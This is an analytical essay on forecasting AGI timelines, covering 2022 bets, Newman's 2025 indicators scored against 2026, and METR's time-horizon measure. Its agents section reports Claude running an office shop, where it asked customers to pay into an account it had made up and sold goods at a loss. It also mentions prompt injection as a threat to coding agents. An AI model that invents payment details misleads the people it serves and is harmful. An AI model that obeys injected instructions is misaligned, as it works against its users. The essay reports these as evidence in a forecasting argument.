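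Those odds made the offer a poor test of the post it answered. As one reader pointed out, someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving within seven years could consistently refuse a bet that required 75% confidence in the milestones. Refusals were also hard to interpret because people who expect AI to end the world, or to make everyone rich, have little use for $500 in 2030. Some readers proposed that the sceptics pay at once and collect a larger sum later if the world carried on. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan had already bet on doomsday this way.

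Accepting a bet shows only which side of the odds a person is on. At even odds, one bettor may put the probability at 49% and the other at 51%, and the result then provides almost no evidence for either forecast. Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but took it because the odds were generous. If he gave the milestones more than a 50% chance by 2030, their arrival could favour Helm-Burger's forecast by less than 2:1, even if Helm-Burger was certain. Barnett said he had never been very confident of winning the 2026 bet either, so losing it could provide little more than one bit of evidence (2:1).

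Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could both accept that AI would do well on them before AGI arrived. But Barnett thought there was a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy, so he could lose the bet on every benchmark and still hold a long timeline.

### Barnett concedes

Barnett's first setback came within three months, when Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems, up from a previous best of 6.9%. He cut his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. By then he had downloaded the problems and found many of them simple, and he noted that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He concluded mainly that MATH was easy, and moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. One reader replied that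 if existing models had been capable of this all along, that was a reason for a much shorter timeline. The reader offered a second bet with a replacement for MATH, which Barnett declined.

This kind of reasoning is dangerous because if a forecaster decides that each test was easy once AI has passed it, no test can ever count as evidence. But Barnett's criticisms were specific, and anyone could have checked most of them in April 2022. He was "quite shocked" at how poorly he had chosen.

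Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid. AI had not yet clearly reached any of the bet's milestones. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% on each of its 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had scored that high on all of them. He conceded because he expected to lose, and thought that if he won it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December. Helm-Burger accepted the early payment but reserved the right to reverse it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

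Barnett's timeline had shortened by then, mostly for other reasons. His *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022) gave a median of 2047, and a most likely year of around 2035, for the first year of world economic growth above 30% or an event of similar importance. His earlier median had been about 2070, so the median wait had fallen from about 48 years to 25. Conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier to language models than he had believed, though he attributed this change of mind to his earlier ignorance of what GPT-3 could do. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20, and thought companies might spend far more on training than he had assumed. He also gave some weight to how nearly everyone else was shortening their timelines.

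After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused, saying his fundamental model had not changed. He had moved his median date for AI that scored very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, but left his median for AI that radically transformed human life at 2047. He thought regulation, war or some other setback could keep very impressive software from changing the world for a long time.

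Three years after the offer, AI had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the dishwashing robot or Tesla milestones, the two that people with short timelines had rejected at the outset. The original LessWrong post had argued in 2022 that AI could become dangerous through extraordinary skill at software engineering even if its grasp of the physical world barely improved. If the bet had depended on the two physical milestones and AI had missed both, Barnett would have won without giving the post's author much reason to expect AGI any later.

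## A 2025 list of indicators for fast and slow scenarios, checked against 2026

In January 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, wrote *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He described the fastest and slowest paths to AGI that he could seriously defend, then looked for public signs that would differ between them within two years. Barnett had picked his milestones first and later decided that most of them were poor tests. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. That is harder than matching people at cognitive work, because a lot of economic activity is physical.

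### The slow path and the fast path

In the slow scenario, training larger models on more data brings only modest gains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep setting records in mathematics and coding, but only on self-contained problems with clear right answers. Problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard, because AI lacks the strategy and taste to choose among the many possible steps. Self-contained problems make up only part of most jobs, which limits the benefit. If AI instantly does half of someone's work, that person can still get at most twice as much done. Fixing AI's other weaknesses takes breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, and these come only every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world is still recognisably the same.

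In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and does much of the AI research, so computing power can make up for shortages of data and researchers. For a while, AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still limited elsewhere, which Newman calls an "awkward intermediate period". Further breakthroughs then allow it to learn from experience, keep its own notes and handle messy problems. Newman admitted that he had no clear idea how AI would learn to handle messy problems so soon, and assumed it would because the scenario depended on it.

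Even in the fast scenario, he thought reaching AGI before the end of 2028 would take unusual luck. He counted one major breakthrough in the 22 months between GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and thought AGI needed several more.

Newman listed nine indicators. If AGI was coming within a few years, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026, with at least one new technique a year as important as reasoning models. Slow, unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. "Agents" in the table are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

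| Indicator | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Gains only where answers are easy to check | Gains spread to work without clear right answers |
| Work outside the chat window | People cut out neat pieces of work for AI | AI searches a company's files and drafts its next marketing campaign |
| Robustness | Tricks and irrelevant details still derail AI | AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists manipulation |
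| Agents | Poor in 2025, with people still awaiting their breakthrough year after 2030 | Mixed results in 2025, wide use in 2026 |
| Long tasks | Trouble with anything over a few hours | People leave AI to work for longer and longer |
| Adoption | Uneven, with inertia and regulation in the way | AI fits into a job as a new employee would |
| Larger models | A modest improvement | A broad leap, preferably before the end of 2025 |
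| Data-centre spending | Possibly a temporary pullback | Continued geometric growth |
| Breakthroughs | One every few years | At least one a year |

Newman gave no probabilities and didn't say how many of these signs he would expect if AGI was coming in 2032 or 2040, although many people put a lot of weight on dates between his two extremes. Readers disagreed about where those extremes lay. One thought the slow scenario was plainly the median and the fast one would take about 20 years, while another said the fast scenario was close to their own median.

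### Spending and larger models

Data-centre spending grew as the fast path required. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans Fortune reported in October 2026 came to as much as $740 billion for that year. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026), in Newman's newsletter Second Thoughts, put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months, with demand growing even faster.

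This is weak evidence for a short timeline, because people with long timelines expected it too. Even Erdil expected training runs to keep growing until at least 2028. Newman's slow path allowed for a pullback but gave no date. Spending could become more informative around 2030. The usual forecast is that by then AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, and the supply of computing power will no longer be able to grow at its present rate.

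One of Newman's readers suggested watching the share prices of AI companies relative to other technology stocks, since investors consider many hard-to-measure signs. Chip stocks then lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported, while Nvidia's revenue was still doubling every year. Reuters attributed the sell-off partly to worries about financing and about the politics of building data centres, neither of which has much to do with how soon AI could do most jobs.

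Larger models were a better test in principle, because the two paths implied improvements of different sizes. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not use the big increase in computing power assumed by the many people who treated it as the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came closer to a broad leap in spring 2026. Newman called it "astonishingly capable" at finding security bugs, and it broke records on software tests. This favours the fast path, although it came a few months after Newman's preferred deadline. AI companies also seldom publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

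### Agents in 2025 and 2026

For agents, 2025 looked like the slow scenario. Newman's *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* (August 2025) found "very little progress on real-world agency" in 16 months and predicted that robust ability was years away. In one of its examples, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for a month. It sold some goods at a loss and asked customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In another experiment, GPT-5 had five days to complete as many computer games as it could. It did about as well as chance at Minesweeper, and spent a day and a half writing a scoresheet and trying to share it.

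By May 2026, Newman was describing an "explosion in use of AI agents". One instruction could set an agent working for hours, and software engineers often ran several at once, with some spending hundreds of dollars a day on them. Early that year, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that one agent, Claude Code, made 4% of public code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The newsletter post *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes his forecast that the share would pass 20% by the end of 2026.

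Outside mathematics, this is the strongest evidence against the slow scenario. In Newman's slow scenario, people would still be announcing the year of the agent well after 2030. But programming is unusually easy to check, and agents were much rarer in other fields. According to Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Analysis* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that 88% of organisations used AI, but in almost every business function, fewer than 10% had deployed agents.

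Agents for work outside the chat window reached the market. Evans (2026) noted in July that OpenAI had followed Anthropic in releasing an agent for general office work. He found the app chaotic, and OpenAI had dropped its AI web browser. Wide use of these products would have been evidence for the fast scenario, but a clumsy launch is quite likely in either scenario.

The adoption indicator was flawed. Newman said that slow adoption due to regulation, inertia or entrenched interests would not necessarily count against a short timeline, so long as those barriers didn't hold up AI research. But if slow adoption is about as likely in both scenarios, so is rapid adoption, and neither helps distinguish between them. The 88% figure is even less informative, because it includes organisations that have only given some staff a chatbot.

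Robustness improved less than the fast path required. In late 2026, Willison (2026) was still designing ways to isolate coding agents in case of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Newman expected this on the slow path. However, for the fast path he had asked only that agents be robust enough that trickery didn't hold back their use, and programmers had adopted them anyway.

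AI was also doing much longer tasks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. METR's measurements of task length rose too. These results contradict the slow path's limit of a few hours, at least for well-specified tasks.

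Maintaining a program is less well specified than copying it. AI can copy a finished program and test the copy against the original, but to maintain one, it has to keep finding out what has gone wrong for users and decide what to do about it. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, observed in November 2026 that none of the recent rewrites of curl in another programming language had his team's latest 200 or so bug fixes.

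### Did AI research have a breakthrough each year?

Progress in 2025 probably failed this test. Even an enthusiastic review by an investment firm, Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025* (2025), described a broad shift in ability but no single breakthrough. Newman had especially hoped for continuous learning, meaning AI that improves at a job by doing it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten still saw no true version of this in 2026. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew the same conclusion from the money AI companies were spending to train models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. That spending would be pointless if AI were soon going to learn on the job.

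The result is hard to score because Newman never defined "breakthrough", as he admitted. One reader counted seven in the previous ten years, starting with a change to neural network design in 2015 and ending with reasoning models. That is about one every year and a half, nearly the pace Newman required for the fast path. If breakthroughs are that common, another one in 2026 would be little evidence that AGI is near, though it would be stronger evidence under Besiroglu's stricter count of one every three years.

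Another reader doubted that AGI needed separate breakthroughs. A language researcher in 2015 might have expected something like ChatGPT to require advances in parsing, word meaning and world knowledge, each taking years, but all three came together as models got larger. Planning, note-taking and persistence might also come together if AI is trained on long sequences of actions. On that view, a year without a breakthrough is no reason to expect AGI later.

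### What the mathematics results show

Reasoning improved most on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Redwood Research's large update in 2026 was about software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still described a gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones. That gap is the central prediction of the slow scenario, but it also appears in the fast scenario during the awkward intermediate period.

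Mathematics is the extreme case. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AI seems to have solved as many as eight, at least in part. Later, AI solved a prominent open problem by itself for the first time, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In September, Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complained of repeatedly having to postpone a blog post on the subject, one week because of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and the next because of an AI-assisted solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

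In Newman's slow scenario, AI would improve only on problems with definite answers, and even there it would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours. The Riemann proof is consistent with the first prediction, because a computer can check every step. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the second prediction is wrong, at least in mathematics.

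How far this should move someone with a long timeline depends on which limit they were relying on. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in 2025 they thought there was a 60% chance that the length limit applied to every kind of problem, and a 40% chance that it applied only where answers are hard to check. Suppose also that the chance of a proof by the end of 2026 was 2% under the universal limit, 25% under the restricted limit, and 30% if AGI was near. The average chance of a proof under the long view was then 11%, so the proof is worth 1.4 bits in favour of AGI being near. Within the long view, the proof raises the probability of the restricted limit from 40% to 89%. For someone who had believed in the restricted limit all along, the proof would be worth only about a quarter of a bit.

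Many people held something like that restricted view. A footnote to Newman's fast scenario cites the AI researcher Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could be trusted to organise a weekend in Boston. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, skeptics about AI risk gave AI a higher chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030 than the concerned group did.

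#### From proofs to untidy work

Automatic checking may make such long tasks possible. When a computer rejects a faulty step, the agent can try another immediately, so it never spends days building on a mistake. A marketing campaign has no such check, so a bad early decision may go unnoticed until the campaign has failed. Collas (2026) argues that mathematics is uniquely suited among the sciences to testing AI companies' claims, because anyone can check a proof. This ease of checking also makes mathematics a poor sample of the work AGI would have to do.

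In the comments on Newman's essay, Thane Ruthenis had explained in advance why success in mathematics might not be convincing. Ruthenis suspected that AI solves problems by fitting stored templates to them, whereas people build a new model of each problem and correct it as they go. In mathematics, AI could get around this weakness by producing candidate proofs and discarding those that fail. Kokotajlo replied that published samples of AI's reasoning on hard problems looked much like a person's, with false starts and changes of direction. Ruthenis agreed that this wasn't brute force, but didn't think the reasoning was strategic enough to sustain much longer work.

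Ruthenis offered to change position if AI could solve ever harder research problems just by working on them longer, with little or no extra supervision. The Riemann proof partly meets this condition, since Alpöge guided the approach but Claude pulled ahead near the end. But one proof isn't enough to tell whether AI can keep solving harder problems by working longer, and Ruthenis wanted to see this in research that requires judgement about what to try.

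Ruthenis had also pointed out that no language model had yet produced a real innovation. Kokotajlo thought steady progress would look like this while models were still below the level needed to innovate. If GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovating, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one, nobody would have seen innovations from any of them, even though each was a large improvement on the last. Language models produced innovations in mathematics within two years of that exchange, which favours Kokotajlo's explanation for their earlier absence. Other fields might be a generation behind mathematics or might not be improving at all, and the results so far would look the same in either case.

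AI has yet to demonstrate some of the judgement that mathematics requires. Bessis solved a well-known conjecture, but in *The fall of the theorem economy* he says he values two of the definitions that made the proof possible far more than the proof. People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in concepts they had chosen, so proving it didn't require AI to decide what was worth proving.

Newman had made a similar point from experience in comments on the 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. He won two silver medals at the Mathematical Olympiad while at school and had by then been programming for nearly ten years, but he would have been little use to an engineering team. He had no idea how to plan a project, organise a large codebase or work out what badly written requirements meant.

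### Newman's verdict and the argument in the comments

Before the Riemann proof, a reader asked Newman how his views had changed. He answered that the world was certainly in the awkward intermediate period and "closer to what I called the fast scenario than the slow scenario", but not fully in the fast one. He said AI was still brittle and lacked taste and high-level judgement. Its most impressive results, particularly in mathematics, seemed to be limited to certain kinds of problem or to offer a proof without deep insight. Patel had drawn a sharper distinction in December 2025, saying that AI was becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones.

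Newman's test would have favoured the slow path at the end of 2025, and a year later it leaned towards the fast one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of Newman's main critics in the comments, also shifted his forecasts first towards slower progress and then towards faster. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible. He also saw a reasonable case that 2025 made automation by 2033 more likely, since a fast trend had held. An ordinary year can therefore be evidence against both very early and very late dates. In 2026, he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028.

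Greenblatt objected mainly that the essay put too much weight on breakthroughs. In January 2025, he gave a 20% chance that within two years AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He thought fast, cheap engineering might be enough, with AI writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring experiments around the clock. Newman thought a tenfold gain would take something close to AGI. As a technical lead, he had never had a team do more than about five times the work he could do alone, because delegating to people who don't understand the situation takes so much effort. He said that if much weaker AI did produce a tenfold gain, his model of the world would be "very confused" and his timeline would probably shorten.

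Ruthenis expected a doubling at most, arguing that companies could already have hired more engineers if engineering labour were what held AI research back, and that the real shortages were computing power and the judgement of senior researchers. Greenblatt and Ruthenis agreed on two cruxes: whether existing methods could produce AI that does most of an AI company's software engineering by itself, and whether making that engineering fast and cheap would greatly speed up research. The coding agents of 2026 are strong evidence that existing methods can automate much of the engineering. The effect on research is harder to see from outside, as Newman had warned. In May 2026, Newman said only that AI seemed to be starting to accelerate its own development.

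## METR's time-horizon trend and the forecasts it permits

Newman and his critics had no common scale for judging how far AI had advanced. METR's time horizon provides one for software work, and forecasters extrapolate its roughly exponential growth since 2019 to estimate when AI can do work that takes people months or years. But steady growth and accelerating growth look nearly the same on this scale for about two years, and people who agree about the trend can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

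### How METR estimates a horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human times. For those, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

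Each AI then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, figures that METR (2026) published in March imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5.

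A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. A 50% horizon describes the success rate across tasks of that length, and the AI's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

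### Where the tasks run out

| AI | Added to METR's plot | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Mythos was the last AI on the original plot, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. None takes more than 30 hours.

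The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days. Changing the tasks was enough to make recent progress look about a quarter faster.

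In November 2026 METR published an updated assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

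### Steady and accelerating growth

Suppose that horizons double every six months. Now take a rival curve whose first doubling also takes six months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings on the rival curve is

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The total never exceeds 60 months, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

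METR's 95% intervals have often run from half the estimate to double it. If its errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a measurement with an interval that wide, taken when the curves differ by *d* doublings, gives an average of about 2.8*d*² bits of evidence for the true curve. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it gives about 0.84*d*² bits.

| Time from the start | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Ratio | Expected bits, usual error | Expected bits, Opus 4.6's error |
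|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4× | 4.3× | 1.085 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 years | 16× | 29× | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 years | 64× | 415× | 6.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 years | 256× | 40,000× | 155 | over 100 | over 40 |
| 5 years | 1,024× | infinite | | | |

After one year the curves differ by only 8.5%, so a measurement barely helps to tell them apart. The gap passes a factor of two shortly after the second year. Opus 4.6's interval extends to 5.5 times the central estimate, and the curves take nearly three years to differ by that factor.

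Measuring many AIs helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because they all attempt the same tasks. One could also check whether the doubling time is shrinking. On the rival curve, the doubling that begins after one year takes 4.8 months instead of six. But METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, on its original suite, ran from 4.2 to 6.9 months, which includes both values.

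The table also assumes that everyone knows the initial doubling time. In practice, someone who believes in steady growth can respond to a high measurement by choosing a shorter constant doubling time. A constant doubling time of five months gives 28-fold growth after two years, almost the same as the accelerating curve. After three years the two curves differ by a factor of 2.8, which is still inside Opus 4.6's interval. The difference becomes unmistakable only in the fourth year, when it reaches a factor of about 50.

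*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's real data, including a steady exponential, an accelerating one and one that levels off, and all four matched the data equally well. The steady exponential gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a 125-year horizon, and the accelerating one gave July 2028 to March 2032. These intervals overlap, so even the arrival of a 125-year horizon might not show which curve was right.

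Forecasts of a sudden jump are easier to test. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third as long. Redwood Research estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

But even a one-year forecast can be hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR published a confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon that contained that whole range.

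Evidence from inside AI companies about whether AI is speeding up AI research could distinguish the curves sooner than the plot can. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which concluded that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. On the accelerating curve above, the doubling time falls to half its initial length after two and a half years. If the study is right and the effect keeps growing, the case for acceleration no longer depends on the shape of the plot. If progress instead sped up only once, to twice the old pace, the result would be a steeper exponential.

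### What horizon would count as AGI?

No particular horizon obviously corresponds to AGI. METR originally extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which it expected AI to reach in 2030. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, accepts in a note for METR (2026) that there is a good argument for AGI having an infinite horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length that people can. If so, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, but the argument doesn't show when.

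The table shows how long AI would take to go from a 16-hour horizon to each of three possible thresholds. The first doubling takes six months in every row.

| Each doubling takes | Growth in first two years | One working month | One working year | 130 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29× | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| the same time | 16× | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 7 years |
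| 10% more time | 12× | 1.9 years | 4.7 years | 14 years |
| 20% more time | 9× | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 30 years |

If growth is steady, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Raising it from one month to 130 years of work delays the forecast date by only a little over five years. The choice matters far more if doublings are getting slower. After two years, the steady curve and the slowest one differ by a factor of 1.7, which is within METR's usual error, but the steady curve reaches 130 working years in 7 years and the slowest takes 30.

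Published forecasts are just as sensitive. Kwa notes that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data with which to set it. (The project has since replaced the time horizon as the model's main input.)

Stricter standards alone don't create a disagreement of decades either. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% reliability delays reaching any given horizon by a little over three doublings, or about 20 months at a steady six-month pace. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a lag of about three years at the same pace. Someone who accepts the curve and still expects AGI in 2060 must think either that the doublings will slow or that this scale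 doesn't measure some necessary abilities.

There are reasons to believe either. Besiroglu's argument about the limits of computing power, for example, is a reason to expect slower doublings. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the recent pace, which it puts at tenfold a year, will slow to the older rate in 2026 or 2027, when training by trial and error takes up a larger share of computing budgets. It still says the recent pace suggests a median of three years to AGI.

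METR's scale misses some abilities, and task length doesn't always predict whether AI will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, and whether AI could do it. Epoch AI describes computer tasks that took people a median of under two minutes but that AI completed only a little over 40% of the time, even though AI could already search texts that would take a person days to read. If the last obstacles to AGI are like those computer tasks, we can't use a longer software horizon to predict when AI will overcome them.

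An opposing objection is that METR may underestimate AI's time horizons. People often fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be a stricter test than matching people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate with people's at each task length. It concludes that faster-than-exponential growth isn't yet well supported on METR's measure but has more support on the proposed one. METR has downplayed its data on human failures because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so the comparison may understate human ability.

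### Criticisms of the measure

#### Tidy tasks

Critics most often object, as Erdil did, that real work is messier than METR's tasks. METR agrees, noting that its tasks need little background knowledge and recommending that a two-hour task be thought of as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. AI does worse on METR's messier tasks, and it also scores substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

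Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference using OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI at work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which makes OpenAI's about 12 minutes.

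These ratios are less precise than they look. Naam converted the horizons on METR's side of the comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR didn't measure them. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. That could matter a great deal at 80% success, because even a perfect AI would only just reach that rate if a fifth of all tasks were impossible.

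But if the 33-fold gap is real and both horizons double every six months, real work is about two and a half years behind the benchmark, a modest correction to a timeline. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the benchmark curve will be little help in predicting when AI can do the job. People who expect skill at tidy tasks to carry over to real work should expect the two horizons to rise together, so comparing them could separate timelines better than another point on METR's plot, though four months is a short period.

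METR's November tasks address the same question. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the failures. Newman's fast scenario also allows for this weakness at first, so changes in these scores over the next few generations of AI will be more informative than the first results.

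#### Too few long tasks

METR has so few long tasks that a handful of results can change an AI's horizon by hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because it had done very well on a few public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. METR tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though its record improved, because the logistic curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

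The estimates of how long tasks take humans also contain error. METR found that 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks fell within a factor of four of the true length, and that correcting for such noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though that figure is very uncertain. Joel Becker of METR said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that the group was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it published.

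METR replies that the slope of the trend matters more than any one point. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in a single AI's horizon barely affects the long-run doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts changed horizons by as much as a factor of 2.3, but always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that might change the slope and that the analysis couldn't rule out.

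A robust estimate of the average slope doesn't help much in measuring acceleration, which depends on whether the slope is changing. For most of the longest tasks, METR has only estimates of how long humans take. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged these times, it could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As successive models passed through that range, their time horizons would grow quickly without a matching gain in ability. They don't dispute the overall exponential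 trend.

#### Selection of tasks

METR mostly builds tasks that AI can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. Kwa accepts that this could bias the trend upwards if the task designers tend to choose the kinds of work at which AI is about to improve. He also points out that AI companies can train on anything a computer can grade, so a benchmark of gradable tasks will tend to overstate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training exercises.

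METR's extension of the method beyond software also has a selection problem. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, but its main analysis left out benchmarks on which task length barely predicted success. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a time horizon means little there, but it also means the study can't show how much of the economy's work has a meaningful horizon.

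#### Should the graph change anyone's mind?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* criticizes forecasts based on the graph for spreading largely unwarranted confidence about timelines. One could go further and argue that the graph warrants no update to timelines at all, because nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI.

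METR's graph is good evidence against anyone who expected AI to stall at software tasks of about an hour. It also changes the expected date of any milestone defined by time horizon. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the summer of 2027 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. Both dates are well ahead of METR's original forecast of 2030. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon would let AI automate most software engineering should therefore expect that automation about two years sooner. But those who think the remaining obstacles to AGI are judgement and messy work can accept the earlier dates and barely change their AGI forecast.

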